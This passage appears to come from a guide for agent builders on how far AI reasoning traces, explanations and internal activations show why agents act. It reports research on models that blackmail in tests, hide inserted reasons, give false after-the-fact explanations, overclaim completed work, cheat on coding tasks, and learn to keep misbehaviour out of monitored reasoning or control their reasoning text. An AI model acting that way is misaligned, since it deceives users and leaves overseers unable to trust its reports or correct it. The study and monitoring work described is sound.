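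The result of such a test also depends on who writes the replacement. *Thought Branches* (2025) replaced single sentences in the reasoning of models that could choose to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten replacements had almost no effect, often because the model ignored or quickly corrected them. Replacements the model generated itself at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. Mouseli and Moayedi's swaps largely avoid this problem because the model itself wrote the swapped-in reasoning, for a nearly identical history.

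*Thought Branches* also found that sentences about self-preservation had little influence on what the models did. An investigator who saw such a sentence just before a blackmail attempt in a trace could easily mistake it for the motive.

### When an agent departs from its plan

An agent may also write that it will do one thing and then do another, a mismatch that a builder can notice without an experiment. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often this happens. They had three recent open-weight models each write a plan, then gave it to a ReAct-style agent running on the same model. A program checked whether the agent carried out every checkable step in the stated order, allowing extra actions in between.

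| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Agents were less likely to follow longer plans in full. On WebArena, Qwen3.6 followed 65.9% of its shortest plans but only 5.4% of those with more than ten steps. This is partly because one missed step is enough to fail the check, and longer plans have more steps to miss. If an agent carries out each step with probability 0.9 independently, it completes a four-step plan 66% of the time and a twelve-step plan 28% of the time.

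An agent can depart from its plan without being at fault or unfaithful. If it plans to search two cupboards and finds the cup in the first, it should stop looking. It made the plan honestly, and its later thoughts may explain the change. Still, when Oota and colleagues used software that enforced the type of plan the model had chosen, success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on the repair tasks. Some of these programs also did other things, such as trying several plans and picking the best attempt, so the gain doesn't come only from enforcing the plan.

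Within a single step, reasoning seems to bring stated judgements and actions closer together. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared models' judgements of whether a task needed a tool with whether they called one. It measured the gap as the share of cases with a correct judgement and a wrong action, minus the share with a wrong judgement and a correct action. On tasks that all required a tool, this gap was 42.6 percentage points for a large Qwen3 model without reasoning and 2.0 for the version that reasons. Mismatches in opposite directions cancel out, so a gap near zero doesn't mean that judgements and actions always matched.

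The most worrying mismatch occurs when an agent writes down a risk and takes it anyway. *Mind the GAP* measures this by flagging runs in which the reasoning contains explicit language about a risk and the agent then makes a forbidden tool call. The measure searches for set phrases, so it would miss a risk described in unusual words. If a flagged warning is genuine, readers learn something useful about the risk from the reasoning, but not why the agent went ahead.

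### What agents report afterwards

Explanations that a model gives after acting can be much less faithful than its chain of thought. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* inserted reasoning that told models to leave an item out of a list, then asked them why the item was missing. It used 50 requests, such as naming the century's greatest scientists, and tested a mild and an extreme reason for each omission. The extreme reason for omitting Einstein was that he was human and the model hated humans. Without an inserted reason, the models left the item out less than 1% of the time.

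| Model | Inserted reason | Left the item out | Admitted the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mild | 56.4% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 73.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Mild | 92.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 91.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mild | 86.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 92.2% | 1.0% |

The models typically gave a respectable reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields, instead of the inserted one. The last column may understate their honesty a little because it appears to include runs where the model had listed the item after all and so had nothing to admit. If so, DeepSeek-R1's rate for mild reasons could be as high as 63% of the affected runs, but the figures for the two Qwen models would barely change.

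Training that discourages hateful statements may also keep a model from repeating a hateful reason, which would explain why models so rarely reported the extreme reasons. But Qwen3-8B rarely reported the mild ones either. A builder who asks an agent to explain its actions could therefore get a false account even when the real reason appears a few lines earlier in the trace.

Agents also misreport what they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* distinguishes this overclaiming from unfaithful reasoning, which misreports why an agent acted. Model developers now look for overclaims themselves. Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its documentation for the Claude 5 models and acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on a subagent's claims without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6 in coding work.

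Many tests of tool use would miss these reports. As Sethi and colleagues point out, such tests score the final answer, so they mark both an invented result and an admission that the tool failed as wrong.

Even an accurate record of tool calls can give a false impression of how the agent reached its answer. *FaithEyes* (2026) cites a finding by Hou and colleagues that when models cropped or enlarged images to answer questions, only about half of the correct answers came with a tool call that captured what the question asked about. In the other runs with correct answers, the agent appeared to gather evidence, but its tool calls can't have supplied the answer.

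### From exam questions to tool calls

Hint tests show that an influence can change a model's output without appearing in its reasoning. Most of these tests use exam questions, but the finding probably applies to agents too. For example, the order in which tools were listed strongly affected which one models picked, but a sentence like line 4 may not mention that the lookup came first in the list.

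The rates measured on exam questions are less likely to carry over to agents. A model can often answer an exam question without writing any reasoning, while an agent may have to combine events from several turns. In Mouseli and Moayedi's full runs, Qwen3-8B broke the locking rule in 22.8% of attempts without reasoning and in 1.4% to 2.3% with it. Reasoning that reduces errors this much is more likely to contain the steps the agent needed, but it could still omit a preference the agent didn't have to work out.

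Agents also act on text from earlier turns, which exam questions don't test. Mouseli and Moayedi looked at cases where the agent correctly noted that a file was unlocked and a background job then locked it. Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases without new reasoning and in 21 with it. A builder who reads only the latest reasoning may miss an outdated earlier note that contributed to the error. The task is small and both models tested come from one developer, so these rates may not apply to a large business agent.

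A builder can run a hint test on the agent itself. Suppose the online shop's agent can look up an order by number or search by email address, and the builder adds "recommended first step" to the description of the email search. The agent searches by email in 30 of 200 runs without the phrase and in 90 of 200 runs with it. Its reasoning mentions the recommendation in 15 of those 90. The phrase accounts for about 60 of the 90 searches, so the corrected measure is 15 out of 60, or 25%. With a hosted model, the builder would see only summaries of the reasoning. If a summary didn't mention the recommendation, the builder couldn't tell whether the model or the summariser had left it out.

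## When reasoning text is informative, and what training does to it

A builder doesn't always need to know everything that influenced an agent. Suppose the shop's returns agent sometimes invents a delivery date when the order record has none. The builder can catch this from a line like "No delivery date here, so I'll assume it took a week", even if the text doesn't explain why the model guessed instead of asking the customer.

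METR's August 2025 study, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, recommends reading a chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model with long or complicated work but doesn't have to be a full account of its reasoning.

Monitorability is the degree to which a reader can predict or detect a given property of the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. The reader, or monitor, is usually another language model. Some definitions also cover what a monitor can learn from the agent's actions, so monitorability depends on which parts of the trace the monitor may read.

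### Measuring what a monitor can detect

OpenAI measures monitorability with tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which Guan and colleagues published in December 2025. As OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes them, a model performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and a grader's labels show whether the monitor was right. There are three types of test:

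- Intervention tests ask whether a change in the agent's environment, such as an added hint, influenced its answer.
- Process tests ask which steps the model took on a problem with few valid solutions.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether the model's behaviour had some measurable property, such as cheating on a coding task.

The score combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of runs without it that the monitor clears. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses six of the tests, defines the g-mean as the geometric mean of the two rates. OpenAI reports its square:

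$$g^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

If a monitor catches 90% of the runs with a guessed date and clears 80% of the others, it scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0, because it clears none. One that flags runs at random with probability $q$ scores $q(1-q)$, which is at most 0.25. For intervention tests, OpenAI also filters out cases where noise obscures the effect of the change.

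Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally more monitorable, and OpenAI saw the same pattern when it compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that could read the reasoning also did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. But Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's.

| What the monitor read | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
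|---|---|
| Reasoning text only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer texts |
| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the gap in the top row came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which were sometimes empty and often omitted or weakened the evidence that the monitor needed. The gap largely closed on three of the tests, including one where a coding task had no honest solution, when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, but it remained on two others. One of these, Patient Opinion, adds an opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning presented what looked like an independent argument. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a builder might learn more from the answer than from the reasoning here.

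The scores also depend on the monitor. On the impossible coding tasks, Sol scored lower in some comparisons because it tried suspicious-looking shortcuts and then undid them, and the monitor mistook these honest runs for cheating. Some of OpenAI's results also rest on very few cases, including an outcome-property result with as few as three positive examples.

Reading the reasoning can make a monitor miss more violations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the monitor missed 19% of violations when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. AISI points out that models from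 the same family may share blind spots, and a convincing reason for a bad action could also mislead a human reader. A sensible precaution is to judge the actions before reading the reasons for them.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

The main argument for expecting reasoning text to be informative comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations. The argument starts from the structure of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models.

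A Transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. During one pass, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late result as the starting point for more work, the model has to write a token, which then enters the first layer with the rest of the input. If the stack has $L$ layers, the model can do at most about $L$ steps in sequence before it writes anything. After $n$ tokens of reasoning, the limit is about

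$$(n + 1)L.$$

A model therefore has to write some intermediate results in the text when a task needs more than $L$ steps in sequence. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand this text, because models learn to write from human language and tend to use words in the chain of thought the way people do. They call these two claims together the externalized reasoning property.

For hard tasks, the argument implies that the text carries some of the computation, but the part a reader cares about might be easy enough for the model to do without writing. A model could also, in principle, use words in a way nobody can decode. For easy tasks, such as looking up order 4417, the argument implies nothing, and the text is informative only if the model tends to write down its reasons anyway. Keeping track of which files are locked is closer to a hard task, since Mouseli and Moayedi's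 agent broke the rule far more often when it wrote no reasoning.

Models also need the text for fewer tasks than they used to. Ward, Gould and Woodruff report in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task a model can complete without any chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. OpenAI's system card for Astra cites AISI evaluations suggesting about a tenfold rise over earlier models. At one doubling a year, a tenfold rise would take more than three years.

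A different network design can raise the limit further. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which send the text through some of their layers repeatedly before writing a token. If the model went through the whole stack $k$ times per token, it could do about $kL$ steps before writing anything. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the method further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

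A new design doesn't always have this effect. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) ran the published tests on DiffusionGemma and the corresponding ordinary Gemma model and found them similarly monitorable, although DiffusionGemma wrote less. The comparison has no result for outcome-property tests because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one public dataset of that type.

### METR's test with harder hints

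The hint tests on exam questions used hints that a model can use without writing anything down, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C. METR therefore used harder hints to test whether the reasoning would become more informative when the model needed to write it out.

METR also controlled for answers that change by chance. When it ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on the same multiple-choice questions without hints, the model corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers on the second attempt. METR therefore replaced these questions with difficult math problems whose answers were whole numbers, and kept only those the model had failed all ten times it tried. If the model then solved one with a hint, it had almost certainly used the hint.

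METR wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange containing a small puzzle about a piece of pasta and a remark that adding 4 to the solution gives the target answer. To measure a hint's difficulty, METR had the model give the hinted number without reasoning first, for many versions of the hint. If the model was right at most 1% of the time, METR classed the hint as requiring a chain of thought.

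The models' reasoning often still didn't acknowledge the hint. METR therefore also used a looser standard, which a chain of thought meets if it either acknowledges the hint or shows every major step from the hint to the answer. Suppose the hint is "7 + 8 × 2". If a chain of thought attributes the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 to a dream, then adds 7 and answers 23, the source is false but a reader can follow the calculation.

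By this standard, METR found only three plausible failures in 21,272 runs where the model needed its reasoning to use the hint. METR wasn't sure about those three, because the model may really have solved the problem.

METR then tested whether a monitor could tell that a model had used a hint at all. The monitor, OpenAI's o3, read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the hint. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a hint and cleared 96.2% of the runs without one, which gives a $g^2$ of about 0.96. Even when the hint needed no reasoning, it caught 99% of the runs. This is probably because a model that hasn't solved a hard problem can't easily produce a convincing solution, so its reasoning looks wrong whether or not it mentions the hint.

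A rate of 96.2% still produces many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If it occurred in 100 of 100,000 requests, this monitor would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 3,800 others. A builder would have to open around 39 flagged traces to find one real case.

The set-up also made detection easier than it would be in practice. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, often ignored the hints, so METR used an unnatural prompt that pushed them to use the hints. Runs with hints therefore had a different kind of prompt from runs without them, and the monitor may have picked up on side effects of that difference. METR didn't design the study to show that monitoring works in real use.

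The results also don't cover simple behaviour. METR expects that a model could let a protected characteristic influence its review of a CV without leaving any sign in the text. An employer whose recruitment agent rejects older applicants because of their age could therefore read every chain of thought and find no evidence of it. Changing the age on otherwise identical applications and comparing the decisions would be a much better test.

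### How training can weaken the link

Models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the grader scores only the final action $a$, training favours whatever reasoning $z$ leads to high-scoring actions.

Suppose the developer also deducts points when a monitor flags the reasoning. Let $R(a)$ be the score for the action, $M(z)$ be 1 for flagged reasoning and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty. Training then tries to raise the average of

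$$R(a) - \lambda M(z).$$

The average can rise because the model stops misbehaving, or because it stops writing about the misbehaviour. If cheating earns a high $R(a)$, leaving it out of the reasoning text may raise the average more than stopping it would. The developer then loses the evidence while the cheating continues. METR mentions research in which training had this effect and drove unwanted behaviour "underground".

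Models that cheat often write down their intention to do so, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch more misbehaviour than one that checks only actions. But training that directly shapes the chain of thought, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, might make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its decisions. Korbak and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025) for both points.

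Training can influence the reasoning text even when no grader scores it. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may change the reasoning too. Human raters who can see the reasoning may also prefer answers whose reasoning looks pleasant. Even without such pressure, rewarding only correct results gives the model no incentive to keep its text readable, and Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the language drifted away from normal English.

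OpenAI has committed not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its leading reasoning models. Its guidelines for reinforcement learning, published in September 2026 as *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, include a rule that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This removes direct pressure from those graders, but indirect pressure can remain.

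Korbak and colleagues warn that showing raw reasoning to customers could also pressure a developer to train it to look safe, to avoid embarrassment or legal trouble. They don't recommend for or against showing it, but their warning is a better argument for withholding raw reasoning than any in the providers' own guides.

Researchers have also tried to make reasoning more informative through training. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) lists earlier attempts that used edited reasoning and rewards based on a monitor's judgement. Zaman and Srivastava warn that a model can learn to mention hints without its text better reflecting the factors behind its decisions.

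### How far models control their reasoning text

If a model can shape its chain of thought on request, it might also be able to do so when it has a reason to hide something. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented a test of this ability. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, and the test counts how often the model complies.

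The 13 models OpenAI tested did badly, and no leading model complied more than 15.4% of the time. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning reduced it. In one small open-weight model, reinforcement learning cut compliance more than tenfold. OpenAI concluded that this kind of control was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring at the time, but it didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low.

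It didn't stay low for long. Because long texts are harder to control, OpenAI's system card for Astra compares chains of similar length. These are the figures for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Control increased in Astra during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what happened in the small open-weight model. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that the new architecture doesn't explain the change. If OpenAI is right, keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough to preserve its value.

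A model's ability to follow formatting instructions may not predict its ability to hide a motive. *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship between control and monitorability across 12 models depended on the type of instruction and test. OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better than Sol. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, though these counts depend on how well the monitor detects misbehaviour in each model.

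OpenAI expects the decline to continue, with more capable models becoming harder to monitor through their reasoning. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that better base models and some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase their control over the reasoning text. OpenAI bases its expectation on these two abilities together, though it calls them imperfect measures of monitorability. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar decline in monitorability in the models it tested before release.

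### Changing the model under an existing agent

When a company replaces an agent's model but keeps its topics, instructions and tools, the answers may improve while the reasoning text becomes less useful. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's, more of them were nearly empty, and its monitorability was lower on almost every test. A builder who moved an agent from Sol to Astra and kept the old effort setting could see the same panel as before, even though there was less reasoning text behind it.

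The builder can check for this before the switch by running a fixed set of requests on both models and comparing the number of reasoning tokens and the share of empty panels. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also provides a prompt that any capable model can use to score the text for legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Neither score shows whether the model that wrote the text used that reasoning.

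It's more informative to test for a fault that the builder cares about. For the returns agent, the builder could collect 50 runs in which the agent made up a delivery date and 50 in which it copied one from the order record. A colleague then reads only the reasoning and decides which runs contain a guess. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| Model | Guesses caught | Other runs cleared | $g^2$ |
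|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 42 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0.76 |
| New | 25 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 0.46 |

The 95% intervals for the share of guesses caught are 71% to 92% for the old model and 37% to 63% for the new one, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When the new model guesses, its reasoning is much less likely to show it. But the new model may guess less often overall, so the builder should count guesses separately.

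With a hosted model, the colleague could read only summaries of the reasoning. That is still the right comparison for a builder who will see only summaries, and it's worth repeating if the provider changes the summariser.

If the new model does worse, the builder can try a higher effort setting, since longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. That costs more and may not help with every fault, as the Patient Opinion results suggest. An ordinary program can catch the invented dates without any reasoning text, by checking before each call that the delivery date matches the order record.

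## What measurements inside the model show about planning and tool choice

In the tests of reasoning text described so far, researchers change a model's input or its reasoning and see what it writes. With an open-weight model, they can also record the numbers the model computes internally as it produces an output, and change some of them. This gives them evidence about the reason stated in line 4 of the order trace without relying on the model's own words.

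### Activations, probes and features

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every token. These numbers are the model's activations, and the list for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Researchers often measure the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins to write.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a hidden state. To build one for the shop's agent, researchers could record the hidden state $h$ for several hundred requests, label each request by whether the agent called a tool, and fit the weights $w$ and $b$ in

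$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability of a call. They would then test the probe on new requests. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen request with a call gets a higher $\hat p$ than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

A high probe score shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The hidden state for "Where is my order 4417?" will reflect what the question is about, and a probe could predict the lookup from that alone. Researchers can check for this by testing whether a classifier given only the request does just as well. A stronger test is to change the hidden state and let the model continue. If the agent then calls a different tool, the part they changed can influence the choice.

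Researchers also look for features, which are activation patterns they can match to a recognisable concept, such as "rabbit". They often find these by training a second network to reproduce part of the model's computation using units that are mostly inactive, then reading the texts that activate each unit.

### A planned rhyme and a sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, arrived at its outputs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the results for general readers. Two of the cases matter most for reading traces.

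In the first, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active before Claude wrote the first word of that line, which suggests it had a rhyme in mind from the start instead of looking for one when it reached the end. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added the concept "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

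Changing the early "rabbit" feature changed both the last word and the words leading up to it, so "plan" is a fair description. Without these interventions, the feature might have been only a passing association with carrots. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits in other language models similar to those in Haiku. It also finds a hint of planning in the unfaithful explanations that Turpin and colleagues collected, since a model that argues for a suggested answer must already have that answer in some form before it writes the argument.

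The second case was the sum 36 + 59. Claude computed the answer along two paths at once. One estimated its size, and the other computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them.

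The arithmetic in Claude's explanation was correct, but the explanation did not accurately describe how Claude computed the answer. Claude gave the explanation after the answer, like an on-demand rationale, so the case is a better reason to distrust explanations written afterwards than to distrust a chain of thought.

Anthropic says that even for short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it shows may be a product of the tools, because researchers trace a simplified stand-in for the model. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are successes. TechSpot reports that tracing one response takes hours. Agents' prompts are far longer because they include instructions and tool schemas, and studies of agents mostly use probes and simpler interventions instead.

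### Reading and switching the choice of tool

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which tool a model would call and then to change the choice. They gave the model two or three example requests for each tool, recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt, and averaged each tool's states into a "tool vector". To predict the tool for a new request, they picked the tool vector closest in direction to the new hidden state.

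If $\bar h_a$ and $\bar h_b$ are the vectors for two tools, adding part of the difference between them should push the model from tool $a$ towards tool $b$:

$$h' = h + \alpha(\bar h_b - \bar h_a).$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and that (3, 1) represented Look Up Order and (1, 3) represented Change Delivery Address. A request with the state (2.8, 1.2) has a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the first and 0.664 with the second, so the predicted tool is Look Up Order. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the push changes the state to (1.4, 2.6). The similarities become 0.728 and 0.985, and the prediction switches to Change Delivery Address.

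On a list of 15 invented tools, this push made eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters call the intended tool in 56% to 78% of 210 pairs. Without it, they called that tool in at most 1%. Random changes of the same size switched at most three pairs. Wu and colleagues made the change at the last layer, where it could affect only the first token. Four of the tools have names that start with the same token, "get", which probably lowered the success rates.

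The push may simply have made the first token of the other tool's name more likely, without affecting the choice itself. That seems to be what happened at the last layer. In the middle layers of the three models that Wu and colleagues examined closely, the push worked better than directly boosting the tool names. When they removed the part of the push that boosted the names, 92% to 100% of the switches remained, so the push in those layers affected something closer to the choice.

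A separate text classifier given only the request predicted the right tool about as well as the model's hidden state did. Without the interventions, the results would not have ruled out that the tool vectors only encoded the request's subject.

The method also fails to separate similar tools, which is where a builder would need it most. It never switched a call between `send_email` and `send_message`, because their vectors were almost the same. On a list of real APIs, the eight models switched to the intended one in only 23% to 37% of pairs. The push usually reached the right subject area, such as finance, but could not separate two APIs within it. The method is therefore unlikely to explain why an agent picked one of two nearly identical tools.

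When the model was switched to a different tool, it often gave inputs that suited the new tool. For a question about Apple's share price, Wu and colleagues switched the model from a stock tool to a search tool, and the input changed from the ticker "AAPL" to the query "Apple stock price". The inputs also changed to fit when they simply wrote the new tool's name for the model, so the inputs may follow from the name and not from a separate plan. Attempts to change a single input value failed.

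Researchers can also use tool vectors to flag likely wrong calls before the model writes them. A wrong call is more likely when a request is about equally close to two tool vectors. On BFCL, a public test of function calling, Wu and colleagues compared this warning sign with three others based on the model's output probabilities. Two measure the gap in probability between the most likely tool and the next, using either the first token of each name or the full names. The third is the probability of the name the model wrote. The figures are AUROC scores for ranking wrong calls above right ones.

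| Model | Gap between tool vectors | Lead by first token | Lead by full name | Probability of the written name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The tool vectors mostly beat the first-token comparison but did not clearly beat the full-name comparison. They also scored higher than the probability of the written name on all four models, though the difference was clear only for Gemma 3 4B. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so these figures are rough. Overriding the model's choice with the predicted one is risky, since doing so on twenty airline tasks changed five models' success rates by between −30 and +5 percentage points.

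### Whether to call a tool at all

An agent may also have to choose between calling a tool and answering directly. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found pairs of prompts in which changing one verb, such as "write" to "discuss", switched the model from calling a tool to answering directly. They traced the difference to features that signal a tool is unnecessary. The rest of the prompt, including role instructions, schemas and templates, had already made calling a tool the default. "Discuss" suppressed this default, while "write" left it mostly intact.

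If the shop's agent works the same way, line 4 gives only part of the reason for the lookup. The customer's question may have mattered partly because nothing in it suppressed a call that the prompt had already made likely.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states indicate that a task needs a tool. They had six models attempt tasks without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. Probes trained on 900 tasks predicted the labels of 2,250 others with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96.

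The title is too strong for this evidence. The probes predicted whether the model would fail without a tool, not whether it would choose to call one. The wording of a task may also reveal its difficulty, since multiplying 235 by 48 is visibly easier than multiplying numbers in the trillions. The probes still scored 0.83 to 0.91 among tasks of medium difficulty, so they weren't merely separating easy tasks from hard ones, but a classifier reading only the text might also do well.

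When a prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. It often wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call. By contrast, the probe for the same model had an AUROC of 0.93.

Sun and colleagues used their probes to cut unnecessary tool calls. If a probe predicted that the model didn't need a tool, their software began the model's response with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and the model continued from there. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The inserted sentence looks like the model's own reasoning, so a builder reading the trace can't tell that other software wrote it unless the trace marks it as inserted.

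### Whether the choice comes before the reasoning

The most direct evidence about line 4 comes from *Therefore I am. I Think* by Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026). They trained probes to predict whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes' AUROC was above 0.9 on both test sets for both models, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The AUROC dropped when the models were about 5% of the way through their reasoning, but was close to 1 by the end.

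The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one made at the end more than 80% of the time. In the other cases, either the first prediction was wrong or the model's choice changed as it reasoned. The early predictions may have succeeded partly because of the requests themselves. In one test set, the cases without a call were those where no available tool suited the request, and a text classifier could often spot these cases.

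Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore intervened too. They subtracted the average hidden state in runs without a tool call from the average in runs with one, and used the difference to push the model towards or away from a call. Each number below is how many times, out of 100 new requests, the strongest push reversed the model's choice.

| Model and test set | From a call to no call | From no call to a call |
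|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

A similar push taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the choices, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the model. But the researchers applied the push while the model read the prompt, reasoned and answered. The experiment therefore shows that the pattern they found before the reasoning can influence the choice, but not that the choice was already fixed at that point.

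With reasoning switched off, the same push made Qwen3-4B add a tool call in 29 cases on When2Call, compared with 62 when reasoning was on. This suggests that the reasoning contributed to the decision. If the decision had already been made before the reasoning began, switching reasoning off shouldn't have weakened the push so much.

The reasoning that accompanied the reversed choices was often poor. In one case, a user asked the model to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. Normally, the model replied that it couldn't play the song. With the push applied, it wrote in its reasoning that the tool didn't match the request, then decided to set the volume to 100.

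Two other AI models classified how the push had changed the reasoning. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on 58 of the 62 added tool calls. In 53 of these, the model had invented facts, input values or user intentions to support the call, and in the other five it had noted a problem and dismissed it. A builder reading such a trace would see an argument for the call but no mention of the push. Because the push was artificial, these numbers don't measure how often an ordinary agent makes up reasons for a choice it was already inclined to make.

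These findings are consistent with Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment, where swapping the reasoning changed whether an agent moved a locked file. Their agent had to work out the file's status from a series of events, while the need for a tool is often clear from the request. Line 4 is closer to the second case. The model may well have been likely to look up order 4417 before it wrote the line, and the line could still accurately describe why.

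### Tracking success through a task

Other studies look at how hidden states change over many steps. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether an agent was on course to succeed. The agent was Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model they had trained on ReAct-style examples. After each step, they had the agent finish the task several times and averaged the final scores. This average is much like the success probability $V_t$, which can help locate a decisive step.

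They then turned these averages into labels with conformal prediction, a method that labels a new case by comparing it with known ones. A step counted as successful if its average was typical of known successful steps and higher than the averages of at least about 90% of known failing ones. The rule for failures was the reverse. Under its assumptions, the method limits each kind of labelling error to 10%. Steps that fitted both groups or neither got no label, so the probes were tested on the clearer cases.

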